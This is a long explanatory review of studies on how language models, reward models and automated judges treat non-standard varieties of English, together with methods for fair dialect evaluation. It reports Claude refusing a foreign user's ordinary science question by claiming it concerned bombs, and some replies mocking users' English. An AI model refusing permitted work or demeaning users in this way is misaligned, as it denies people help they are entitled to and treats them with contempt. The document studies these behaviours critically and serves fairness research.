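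Refusals explain part of Claude's lower scores. Across all the experiments, it declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. It refused one such user's science question, saying it would not discuss bombs and suggesting fishing or folk music instead, but answered the same question when it came without a biography. Some replies mocked the user's English, including one that began, "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans".

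These biographies are partly caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have similar information about a user, and the user's dialect could suggest some of it. Such inferences about the user are unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4 does worse on dialect benchmarks. In the experiments on country and education, no biography lowered its score by more than about three points, while it lost 11 points on Zhou and colleagues' rewritten MMLU questions.

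Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, looked at replies to messages that people had really written. They took letters, text messages and social media posts in ten varieties of English and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reply. Speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales. When GPT-3.5 simply replied, without instructions to imitate the writer, its replies to the eight non-standard varieties did worse than its replies to standard American and British English in several ways:

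- 25% worse for demeaning content
- 19% worse for stereotyping
- 15% worse for condescension
- 9% worse for understanding the message

The last figure is a difference in average ratings, so it does not mean that GPT-3.5 misunderstood 9% more of the messages. Raters also found the replies to non-standard varieties about 10% more respectful, which Fleisig and colleagues had not expected.

The messages are real, so the dialect is natural, but they are not the same messages written in different dialects. The Singaporean examples are text messages, the Nigerian ones are letters and the American ones come from Reddit, so they differ in subject and formality as well as dialect. Each variety also had its own raters, who may have used the scales differently. The results are good evidence that some speakers found the replies unpleasant, but weaker evidence that dialect was the reason.

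When Fleisig and colleagues prompted the models to imitate the writer's style, speakers rated GPT-4's responses 10% better than GPT-3.5's for comprehension but 18% worse for stereotyping. One Singaporean called an exaggerated imitation of Singaporean English "slightly cringeworthy". A newer model may therefore comprehend a dialect better but still stereotype its speakers.

### A test on a newer model

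Apart from the small models in *DiaLLM*, all the models in these accuracy comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, as an email assistant. The model answered 400 questions about an email archive and carried out requests in two other benchmarks, ToolTalk and WorkBench. Chen and colleagues converted the requests with Multi-VALUE and used another model to discard any conversions that changed what was being requested. They also rewrote the requests in other styles, including one with learner-like errors.

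| Request | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Plain, direct rewording | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Learner-like errors | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| A hint instead of a direct request | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |

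On the email questions, every variety lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Four plain rewordings in Standard English changed accuracy by half a point at most, so rewording alone probably doesn't explain the dialect losses. Most of the loss occurred after the system had found the right email, when the model misread the request or gave a wrong answer.

The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, and just shortening the requests lowered success by 9 points, about as much as Singaporean English did. The dialect versions also used as many dialect features as the conversion program allows, more than many speakers would put in an email. The authors read a sample of the rewritten requests, but it covered only the styles, not the dialects.

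The change in the table that hurt performance most on both ToolTalk and WorkBench kept the wording in Standard English but replaced a direct request with a hint, such as a remark that the user needed something. People often make polite requests this way in every variety of English. If speakers of one variety tend to be more indirect, the model could serve them worse even if it understood their grammar perfectly, and a benchmark that changes only grammar would not detect the problem.

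## Are models' own answers marked down when they are not in Standard English?

Like a student's essay, a language model's answer in African American English or a learner's English may be correct and still lose marks. Its wording may differ from the answer key's, or an automated judge, a human rater or a reward model may score standard prose higher. Reward models matter most because their scores also shape how models write.

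A low mark can have three causes, and only one of them is a penalty for the variety of English used. These are invented answers to the problem about Sam's lunches, in which his mother needs nine bills.

| Answer | Why a grader might mark it down |
|---|---|
| She need eight dollars, cause lunch cost $1.75. | The answer is wrong. |
| She be needing nine dollars right now. | The model has imitated the dialect badly. |
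| She need nine dollars, cause eight ain't enough. | The grader dislikes the dialect. |

The second answer misuses the habitual "be". That error needn't matter to a maths teacher, but a user who had asked for African American English could fairly complain about it.

A model's answer in another variety of English may get a low mark because its content is wrong, because the model imitates the variety badly, or because the grader marks down the variety itself. Translating the answer into Standard English and grading it again will show whether the content is wrong, but it won't separate the other two causes, since the mark should rise in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need speakers of the variety to judge whether the original sounds right.

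Researchers have tested thousands of students but know far less about whether models' answers are marked down when they are not in Standard English. The most direct evidence is one study of 17 reward models, and most of its dialect text came from a conversion program. The research also focuses on African American English, so it is a poor guide to answers in learner English.

### Answer keys and automated judges

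A program that compares answers with a key may reject a correct answer written in a dialect. If the key is "none" and the program accepts only an exact match, it will reject both "she ain't got none" and the Standard English "she has none left". The key therefore disadvantages a variety only if correct answers in that variety fail to match it more often. Test makers can avoid most of the problem by asking for the final answer as a single letter or number.

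Automated judges are harder to check. The models that marked down informal essays in the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues would probably also mark down another model's informal essay, since the experiment didn't depend on who wrote the essays.

Judges often compare two answers instead of marking one at a time, and this may make them harsher on dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English that crowd workers had rewritten in Standard English. Three models rated both versions from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulation. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the Standard English versions as more articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. When they saw the two versions side by side, most of the gaps grew. For DeepSeek-V3,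 the average increase was 52%.

These ratings were of people's tweets, and a judge that rates a tweet as inarticulate might still mark a correct answer as correct. The crowd workers may also have tidied the tweets as they translated them, in which case some of the difference in articulation would be real. But choosing between two answers is much the same task as the side-by-side test, so the result is a reason to test judges on pairs of answers too.

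Other known biases could indirectly affect how judges score answers in a dialect. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes judges that favour longer, more elaborate and more agreeable answers, or answers that cite authorities, even when the additions are irrelevant. If answers in a dialect tend to be shorter and blunter, these judges would score them lower than Standard English answers for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found that most judges leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, some judges nearly always chose the English answer and others nearly always chose the other one. It is therefore risky to assume that all judges share one bias, though a preference between languages may not carry over to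 varieties of English.

### Seventeen reward models

Like essay-scoring engines, reward models can copy the prejudices of the people whose ratings they learn from. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, point out that developers disclose little about who these raters are, and that earlier research found racial bias in how people label tweets as offensive.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They took 1,843 requests from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each request comes with two answers, one known to be better. A program converted the requests and answers into African American English by applying ten grammar rules, then ten spelling rules that imitate pronunciation.

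On average, the reward models gave the better answer the higher score about 78% of the time when everything was in Standard English and about 74% of the time when everything was in African American English. All 17 models did worse in African American English, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

Both answers were in the same dialect, so a general penalty for the dialect would lower both scores and can't explain the fall. The reward models had become worse at telling a good answer from a bad one. In one case, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the request was in Standard English, but scored the answer that gave away the PIN higher when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

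Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same text in the two varieties.

| Comparison | Source of the dialect text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in each variety | Conversion program | All 17 models scored Standard English higher, by 0.68 standard deviations on average |
| Tweets and other short texts in each variety | People | 6 models scored Standard English higher, 9 scored African American English higher and 2 showed no clear difference |
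| Answers in each variety to a request in African American English | Conversion program | All 17 models scored Standard English higher, by 0.57 standard deviations on average |

When requests were in African American English, reward models preferred the Standard English answer by an average of 0.57, compared with 0.62 when requests were in Standard English, so writing in African American English made a reward model only slightly more willing to accept an answer in it. We calculated both averages from the published results. If 0.57 is in standard deviations of the differences between paired scores, and those differences follow a bell curve, the Standard English answer would win about seven times in ten. A model trained on these scores would learn to reply in Standard English to everyone.

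The second row weakens the case that reward models penalize the dialect itself. They consistently scored Standard English higher only when a program had written the dialect. Speakers of African American English rated text from the program that applies the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One converted answer spells "upload" as "uploat". Some of the low scores may therefore be due to poor imitation of the dialect.

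The comparison of human-written texts has its own faults. Most of the texts were tweets, which are unlike a chatbot's answers, and the reward models scored them without any request. In most of these pairs, the African American English text was the original and the Standard English text was the translation, the reverse of the RewardBench pairs. Reward models that prefer original text to rewritten text would therefore lean towards Standard English in the RewardBench pairs and African American English in these. In a better test, speakers would write good and bad answers to real requests in both varieties.

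*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) kept the correct answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. Most of the ten reward models scored the answer differently when the dialect changed, but the differences were small and their direction varied by subject. Scores were higher after Standard English questions in programming, and slightly higher after African American English questions in logic and planning. So these reward models did not consistently give an answer a lower score because of the user's dialect.

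Yang also gave the reward models single words or parts of words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than words found only in the Standard English texts, such as "regardless". The models evidently don't mark down every word associated with the dialect. But "lil" may have scored higher because it sounds friendlier, and the test is very different from grading a real answer.

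### How training changes a model's English

If reward models favour Standard English, we would expect training on preferences to make models reply in it more often. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested this with ten families of models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They wrote 287 requests, each in Standard American English and in six other varieties, and measured how far the replies followed the user's English:

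ratio = difference between the replies / difference between the requests

A ratio of 1 means the replies to two versions of a request differed as much as the versions did, and 0 means the replies didn't differ. These are the ratios for one of the models, OLMo-2-7B.

| User's English | Before chat training | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 0.413 | 0.009 |
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.058 |
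| African American English | 0.022 | about 0 |

Training made the replies more standard for everyone, including British users. The model had barely matched African American English to begin with, so preference training can't be the main reason it didn't use the dialect. The ratio had also fallen to nearly zero before preference training, after the developers trained the model on example answers.

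Kou and colleagues then looked for bias that might not show in the replies themselves. They measured how training changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English. After they adjusted for length and for how likely each reply already was, training on preferences favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) in all ten model families. The average difference was 0.020 per token on a logarithmic scale, where a token is a word or part of a word. Over a reply of 100 tokens, that comes to a factor of about seven (e² ≈ 7.4).

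This result calls for caution because Kou and colleagues chose the analysis after registering their plans. In the registered analysis, the effect was clearly above zero in only two of the ten families. The study also compared British and Australian spelling with the grammar and vocabulary of the other varieties, so training may have affected spelling and grammar differently, regardless of a variety's prestige.

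Chatbots also treat varieties of non-standard English differently. Kou and colleagues tested five chatbots, which hardly ever matched African American English (ratios of at most 0.009) but matched Nigerian Pidgin more often (ratios of 0.116 to 0.502).

### How well do models write African American English?

Models can write African American English when asked, but their version differs from the way people use it. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write interviews and tweets in the dialect, then compared these with recorded interviews and real tweets. For each of seven grammatical features, they counted how many sentences per 10,000 contained it. Three of the features are shown here.

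| Feature | Type of text | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | Interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual "be" | Tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| "Ain't" | Interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| "Ain't" | Tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Double negatives | Interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Double negatives | Tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |

All three models used fewer double negatives in the interviews than people did. This fits a finding in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* that double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered models' preference for Standard English most strongly. But models sometimes used more dialect than people did. Llama used "ain't" in tweets more than three times as often as people, while GPT-4o-mini almost never used it in interviews.

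The counts for the rarer features are less certain than they look. Dunlap and McCoy report that their program was 99% accurate at detecting habitual "be" in a sample of about 500 sentences. At the rate in the table, 500 interview sentences would contain only one or two examples, so a program that never detected habitual "be" would be more than 99% accurate.

The models' stories also often included absent fathers, gangs and a childhood in poverty, although Dunlap and McCoy's prompt for the interviews gave only the speaker's race, gender and city. A reader might fairly mark down such a story for stereotyping, even if its grammar is good.

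In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) tested whether models use the dialect when nobody has asked for it. They gave models 100 extracts from recorded conversations between speakers of the dialect and had them write the next turn, 50 times for each extract. At least one of the five dialect features they checked for appeared in 7.5% of the turns by GPT-4.1 mini and 7.1% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 14% of the speakers' real turns. Because there were only 100 real turns, the true human rate could be between about 8% and 22%, but the models were probably below it.

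When Gemini reasoned before answering, its rate fell from 7.1% to 5.0%, even though reasoning made it much better at *recognising* the same features. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that models learn to reason mainly from maths, logic and programming problems, which may be written in more standard English.

Their experiment doesn't test that explanation, which would require comparing models trained on different data. It compared one model with reasoning switched on and off. The drop is also less certain than one might expect from 5,000 turns per setting, because most of the dialect came from a few extracts. For a handful of them, a model used the dialect in nearly all of its 50 attempts. Each prompt also included a summary, apparently in Standard English, of what the next turn should convey, which may have made every model's wording more standard.

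De Timmerman and colleagues also compared the quality of the models' turns, but no speakers of African American English were available to judge them. One linguist judged 200 pairs of turns and preferred GPT-4.1 mini to Gemini about three-quarters of the time. The linguist usually preferred the longer turn, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the longest turns, so this result is weak evidence of what speakers would prefer.

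Black Americans judged models' dialect more favourably than the feature counts would suggest. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025), 228 Black Americans rated short passages without being told whether a person or a model had finished them. They found the models' African American English about as authentic as transcribed speech, and neither mocking nor offensive.

The two results are compatible. Sandoval and colleagues gave the models several examples of real African American English to follow, while Dunlap and McCoy gave them only instructions. A person reading one short passage also can't tell that a model uses "ain't" three times too often across thousands of tweets.

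Models don't always write well in varieties other than Standard English. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT-4 was asked to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English. The model exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, which few academics would use in an abstract.

Rewarding a model for using more dialect features doesn't solve this. In *DiaLLM*, models trained this way used more of the rewarded features, but their writing did not become more recognisable as the intended variety. Many of the features occur in several varieties, so a model can use many of them without sounding like a speaker of any particular variety.

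### What users want

A preference for standard answers may also reflect what users want. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which English they would want from a model in seven situations. For email, they tended to prefer Standard English. In more casual settings, they were more open to African American English, and many wanted to be able to choose. In some settings, such as text messages, they were more willing to let the system detect and adapt to their dialect.

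Speakers may also dislike a chatbot that uses their dialect without being asked. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study by Finch and others in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower when the chatbots used more of the dialect's features. They also cite interviews with Black users who felt alienated both when AI writing tools failed to recognise their dialect and when the tools tried to imitate it. A Black customer could easily feel mocked if a company's chatbot suddenly said "finna" to her.

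A preference for Standard English can be fair, because reward models are usually meant to measure how helpful an answer is, and the right kind of English can be part of that. If someone asks in African American English for help with a letter to a bank, they probably want a reply in Standard English, and a reward model should prefer it. It is still unfair if a reward model is worse at picking the better of two answers when both are in dialect, or if a judge lowers a maths mark because of "ain't".

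It also doesn't justify giving everyone the same English, since the people in the survey wanted a choice. Kou and colleagues tried to train a small model to match its users' English by adding examples in which the better reply was in dialect. With enough of these examples, the model started to use dialect, but it also did so with people who had written in Standard English. Its Singlish replies contained, on average, more than twice as many of the trained features as the users' own messages.

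They then added examples that penalised too much dialect, or any dialect in replies to users writing in Standard English. This removed most of the excess, but when users asked in dialect for a reply in Standard English, the model still used about two dialect features every 300 words.

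## How should the school methods be applied to language models, and where do they fail?

School researchers ran into most of the problems in these studies of language models long ago. However, some of their methods are unnecessary for models and others are misleading, because models differ from human test-takers.

### The same test-taker twice

A child who has just solved the problem about Sam's lunches may remember it when she sees it in another variety of English, so school researchers usually compare different children. They may match the wrong ones, as when a DIF analysis pairs Ana with Carla, who is weaker at maths. With a model, we can in effect compare Ana with herself. The same model answers each question in both varieties in separate sessions, so its skill (S) cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. The group tested also stays the same, whereas school groups change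 when students are reclassified.

This works only if the model stays the same throughout. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a trait doesn't change during a short test in which the test-taker learns nothing, even if the answers vary. Models sometimes answer the same prompt differently, so researchers should turn off the randomness or ask each question several times and average the results. They should also switch off any memory of earlier conversations.

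A model whose training data included the Standard English version of a test is harder to deal with. Popular benchmarks are on the internet, and developers train models on internet text. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model reword nearly 53,000 benchmark questions five times each, all in Standard English, and tested 34 models. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 scored lower on a random mix of wordings than on the original ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

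Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the original questions. Their evidence is thin, because the link they found between a benchmark's age and the number of models affected was not statistically significant. But if they are right, memorisation made the Standard English score too high, while the dialect score is about right. Some of the gap that researchers attribute to dialect would then come from memorisation.

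### Training data as schooling

Training data does for a model roughly what lessons do for a student. A student who only half understood her lessons may have learned less maths. In a paired comparison, however, the same trained model answers both versions of a question, so a lower score in Nigerian English can't be because it never learned the maths. Its training data may have included too little Nigerian English for it to follow the question.

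Comparing models with different training is more like comparing students from different schools, but researchers can give models the same content in different languages, which no education researcher could do with students. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained some models on a large collection of English text and others on a Spanish translation of it, then tested each model in the language it was trained on.

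On a set of easy science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. Those scores came from a common shortcut, in which a program checks which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability. This method favors answers in familiar wording, whether or not they are correct. When the two models had to write their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

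Janeiro and colleagues then gave every answer choice several wordings and counted only the most probable one:

score of a choice = highest log-probability among its wordings

This reduced the false gap between models from more than two points to less than one. They also trained an English model on text translated from English to Spanish and back, and wording affected its scores too. So a difference in phrasing can look like a difference in knowledge even within one language.

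The translations may have lost some information, so the models may not have stored exactly the same facts. Picking the best wording shows whether a model has stored a fact in some form, but this doesn't help a user whose own wording fails to retrieve it.

### Rewriting as an accommodation

If a grader seems to mark down answers in a variety of English, we can rewrite them in Standard English before grading. We can judge this rewriting as we would an accommodation for a student, by its differential boost. Suppose it raises the average mark of answers in Singaporean English by 0.9, but also raises the mark of answers already in Standard English by 0.4. The rewriter evidently improves answers in general, so only 0.5 of the gain, the differential boost, is specific to Singaporean English.

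Even that 0.5 could be misleading if the rewriter corrected the reasoning in the Singaporean answers more often. Rewriting also makes no sense when the user asked for Singaporean English.

Accommodations also serve a different purpose in schools than in chatbot testing. A school can use Ana's score on a plainer maths test to measure how much maths she has learned. A chatbot's users, however, type questions in their own English and receive its answers as written. A score obtained after rewriting the questions or answers can show where the fault lies, but it doesn't measure the service users get unless the developer builds the same rewriting step into the product.

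### Who is wronged by an unfair score?

A low mark can harm Ana by putting her in the wrong class. A model's score can be unfair even if the model has no interests of its own. We can call a score unfair when it supports a false conclusion that harms particular people, who in a model's case are usually users or developers.

Suppose a bank in Lagos is choosing between two chatbots (the figures are invented).

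| | Standard English | Nigerian English |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90% | 80% |
| Chatbot B | 87% | 86% |

If the bank looks only at the Standard English scores, it will choose chatbot A. Customers who write in Nigerian English will then get more wrong answers than they would from B, and B's developer will lose a sale. The 90% is a sound measure of how A handles Standard English, but it doesn't show that A is better for these customers.

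The 80% isn't unfair to A either, because it accurately describes what many customers would experience. This is the largest difference from the school case, where any marks Ana loses on a maths test because of difficult wording are normally a measurement error. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer because of a customer's English has failed at part of its job.

If a researcher instead wanted to know whether A can do compound interest at all, the customer's English would be irrelevant to what is being measured, and A's lower score in Nigerian English would understate its ability. A reward model that gives low scores to correct answers written in dialect is unfair in the same way, because it leads developers to conclude that the answers are bad.

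### Do human tests measure the same thing in a model?

Some researchers think the whole comparison with human testing is a mistake. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse.

Their argument is that test makers fit a test to a particular population. They write questions, try them on a sample of people, and check that the answers reflect the trait they want to measure. A simple model of one answer is

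X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the answer depends on it, α is a baseline and ε is noise. If λ and α differ between two groups, the same score means different things in each. If they don't differ, the test has measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the trait should give the same pattern of answers regardless of group. Nobody can assume that measurement invariance holds between people and language models.

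Sühr and colleagues' main example is personality. Questionnaires often include reversed statements, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that gives the same reply to every statement will therefore score near the middle of the scale, as the average person does, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a human-like personality.

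The objection is a good one against claims that a model "reads like an eighth-grader", or that it would make a competent lawyer because it passed the bar exam. It is much weaker against paired comparisons. If a model answers a question correctly in Standard English and wrongly in African American English, we can say the wording changed the result without assuming the model has the same mathematical ability as a child. Sühr and colleagues themselves describe such direct experiments as an advantage for AI researchers over psychologists.

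Part of the objection still applies, because the two versions of a question might measure different things in the same model. A model could recall the answer to a question it had memorised in Standard English but have to work it out in Nigerian English. Researchers should also report the drop in scores on dialect versions by subject, because an average over the whole benchmark mostly reflects subjects with many questions. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 on chemistry.

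Zhuang and colleagues argue for borrowing more from human testing. One of their examples is a reading question that better AI systems were more likely to get wrong. The question was why demand for rentals had decreased, and the official answer was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased. Statistics designed for school exams flagged it as a bad question. They also cite researchers who estimated models' full MMLU scores quite accurately from 100 carefully chosen questions.

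Neither use requires a model to have a human trait. The methods work as long as models' answers follow a regular pattern, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) takes roughly this middle position, arguing that human constructs may not carry over to AI but that the principles of good testing can guide new tests. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) likewise keeps the requirements of validity and freedom from bias while discarding some other parts of human testing.

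The same statistics could help with dialect benchmarks. If strong models do worse than weak ones on a question only after someone has rewritten it, the rewrite is probably at fault. This comparison might flag the question about boxes of apple pie, whose rewritten wording contradicted itself.

### DIF across languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied DIF analysis to about 100 language models. They tested the models on translated versions of two benchmarks: MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and 400 MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

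The groups in this analysis are languages, and the same models answer in all of them. Dhar and colleagues estimated how difficult each question was in each language. Some languages are harder for models overall, so the researchers put the estimates on a common scale using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier in translation than this adjustment predicted.

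On average, 48.3% of the MGSM questions and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed DIF relative to English, though the MMLU average depends heavily on one language. Telugu and Swahili had the highest rates on MGSM, at 63%.

| MMLU translation | Questions with DIF |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% |
| French | 22% |
| German | 25% |
| Chinese | 26% |
| Japanese | 27% |
| Swahili | 69% |

Without Swahili, the average would be about 24%. Among questions with DIF on either benchmark, the typical shift was large enough to change a model's chance of a right answer by roughly 38 percentage points. Dhar and colleagues conclude that test makers should check translated questions one by one and fix or remove the bad ones.

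That is sensible advice, but the percentages may be too high. The test for each question treats the models as independent test-takers, and Dhar and colleagues took their models from a public leaderboard. Sühr and colleagues observe that many models on that leaderboard derive from very few original models. A hundred closely related models provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones, so some of the apparent shifts could be due to chance.

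As in schools, the percentages also leave out any burden that all the questions share. Researchers can measure that burden in models by subtracting the score on one version from the score on the other, because the same models took both. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does something similar with questionnaires in Chinese and English. It pairs each model's answers to the same question in the two languages, and states that this is not conventional DIF.

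We can learn little from Dhar and colleagues' results about how many questions would shift between varieties of English. Translating English into Telugu changes the alphabet and nearly every word, whereas all four words in the dialect sentence "She need nine dollars" are also Standard English. Questions in a dialect might therefore shift less often, just as questions in Spanish shifted less often than those in Swahili.

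But a dialect's similarity to Standard English also causes problems. A model may mistake a sentence in African American English for faulty Standard English and misread it, which wouldn't happen with a separate language such as Telugu. Converted exam questions may also be unlike anything the dialect's speakers write, because hardly anyone sets a chemistry exam in African American English, whereas schools in Spain set them in Spanish. A dialect benchmark should therefore consist mainly of things people would actually ask a chatbot.

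### Writing the questions

The bank in Lagos could test a chatbot properly with methods from both fields. It should first name the construct, which could be serving its customers or calculating interest. Understanding Nigerian English is part of the first but not the second.

The bank then needs speakers of Nigerian English to write the questions, or at least check them. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), three people judged questions that models had rewritten in various styles, including African American English. None of the three had formal expertise in the dialect. Their agreement on those rewrites was low, at 0.45 for one model's versions and 0.59 for another's, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

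Having native speakers write the test sentences is better than having them check sentences written by a model. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) used 260 sentences in four varieties of English. A model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them. The paper acknowledges that these versions still reflect what a model has learned about Nigerian English. A checker can reject a phrase that sounds wrong, but may not notice which phrases the model never used. Several writers are better than one, because a test written by one person may measure that person's habits.

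Automatic checks are useful but limited. Chen and colleagues, who tested the email assistant, used a program to confirm that each rewritten request kept all the original numbers. The faulty apple pie question would have passed this check because it kept all its numbers. A better check is to give the rewritten question to other speakers who haven't seen the original and see whether they reach the same answer.

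### The control rewording

Changing a question's wording can change a model's answer even when both versions are in Standard English. The bank therefore needs a third version of each question, reworded in Standard English about as much as the Nigerian version was.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 models. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but up to 23% of answers switched between right and wrong. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% with the original wording and 89.2% averaged over all the wordings. If the new wordings had been in dialect, a researcher without a control for rewording might have reported a dialect penalty of nearly five points.

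Some of that drop may come from faulty rewording. People who checked about 1,250 of the pairs agreed that the two questions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If up to 8% of the rewordings changed the question's meaning, that alone could lower a model's score by several points. A control helps with this too, but only if its writers make mistakes about as often as those who write the dialect version.

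Spelling needs a separate control if the dialect version contains unusual spellings. A student's slips roughly cancel out over a long test, but the effects of typing errors on a model's verdicts don't always cancel out. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, had four models judge whether 3,822 short texts favoured one of two people, then added typing errors and informal spelling. This noise was far more likely to change a verdict from "neither" to bias than the reverse. With a moderate amount of noise, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts, and an older, smaller Llama model changed up to 12%.

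One of their comparisons used two nearly identical noisy versions, one ending sentences with "lol" or "idk" and the other with particles from varieties of English, such as the Singaporean "lah". The Llama model changed 10.6% of its verdicts for the first and 12.0% for the second. Without the "lol" version as a control, a researcher might have attributed the whole 12% to the particles.

### A thousand questions

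Suppose the bank writes 1,000 questions and the chatbot gets 820 right in Standard English and 780 right in Nigerian English. Between the two versions, 70 right answers become wrong and 30 wrong answers become right, for a net drop of 40.

| | Right in Nigerian English | Wrong in Nigerian English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in Standard English | 750 | 70 | 820 |
| Wrong in Standard English | 30 | 150 | 180 |
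| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test, which statisticians use for paired results like these, shows whether the drop could easily be due to chance. It uses only the 100 questions on which the result changed:

(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the other 900 contain no information about a difference between the two versions. If the variety made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and reach 16 less than one time in ten thousand, so the drop is very unlikely to be luck.

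*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to compare models' answers to prompts in Chinese and English. To allow for small samples, some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give 15.2 here. If only a handful of answers change, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better, as Chen and colleagues did for their email questions.

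The pairing is valuable because the equivalent statistic would have been only 5 if the bank had treated the 820 and the 780 as scores on two unrelated sets of questions. Keeping only the 820 questions that the chatbot first got right would exaggerate the loss to 8.5%, because it would leave out the 30 gains.

Now suppose that the chatbot gets 800 of the control rewordings right. Rewording alone has cost it 20 questions, which leaves 20 for the variety:

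(820 − 780) − (820 − 800) = 20 questions, or 2 points

This applies the logic of differential boost to a loss instead of a gain. Rewording accounted for half of the apparent dialect penalty.

The statistic of 16 applies to the whole drop of four points. To test the two points that remain, the bank has to compare the Nigerian version with the control, question by question. If the chatbot gets 55 questions right only in the control and 35 right only in the Nigerian version, the statistic is 20² / 90 = 4.4, just above the usual threshold of 3.84. If those counts are 70 and 50, the difference is still 20 questions, but the statistic is 20² / 120 = 3.3, and chance becomes a reasonable explanation. A real effect of two points can therefore be hard to confirm even with 1,000 questions. Using several control rewordings would also help, because a single one might be unusually easy or hard.

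Which figure matters again depends on the construct. A linguist who wants to know how Nigerian English affects a model needs the two points. The bank mostly needs the 780, since its customers will be writing in Nigerian English whatever causes the wrong answers. It should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a chatbot that misunderstands customers needs a different fix from one that won't reply.

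### Grading longer answers

Essays and advice have no answer key, so researchers have to test the grader. They need to give it texts with the same content in different varieties of English. Collecting real texts in each variety isn't enough, because the writers may also differ in ability, as Gayed notes of TOEFL writers with different first languages.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) describes a careful version of this for AI systems that review scientific papers. It rewrites the same paper in two styles, one more typical of native English-speaking academics and one more typical of non-native ones, and checks that the science is unchanged. The differences are subtle, such as "no straightforward matter" in the native version and "difficult" in the non-native one. Both versions would be acceptable in a journal, so errors or a caricature of learner English can't explain a reviewer's preference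 for one.

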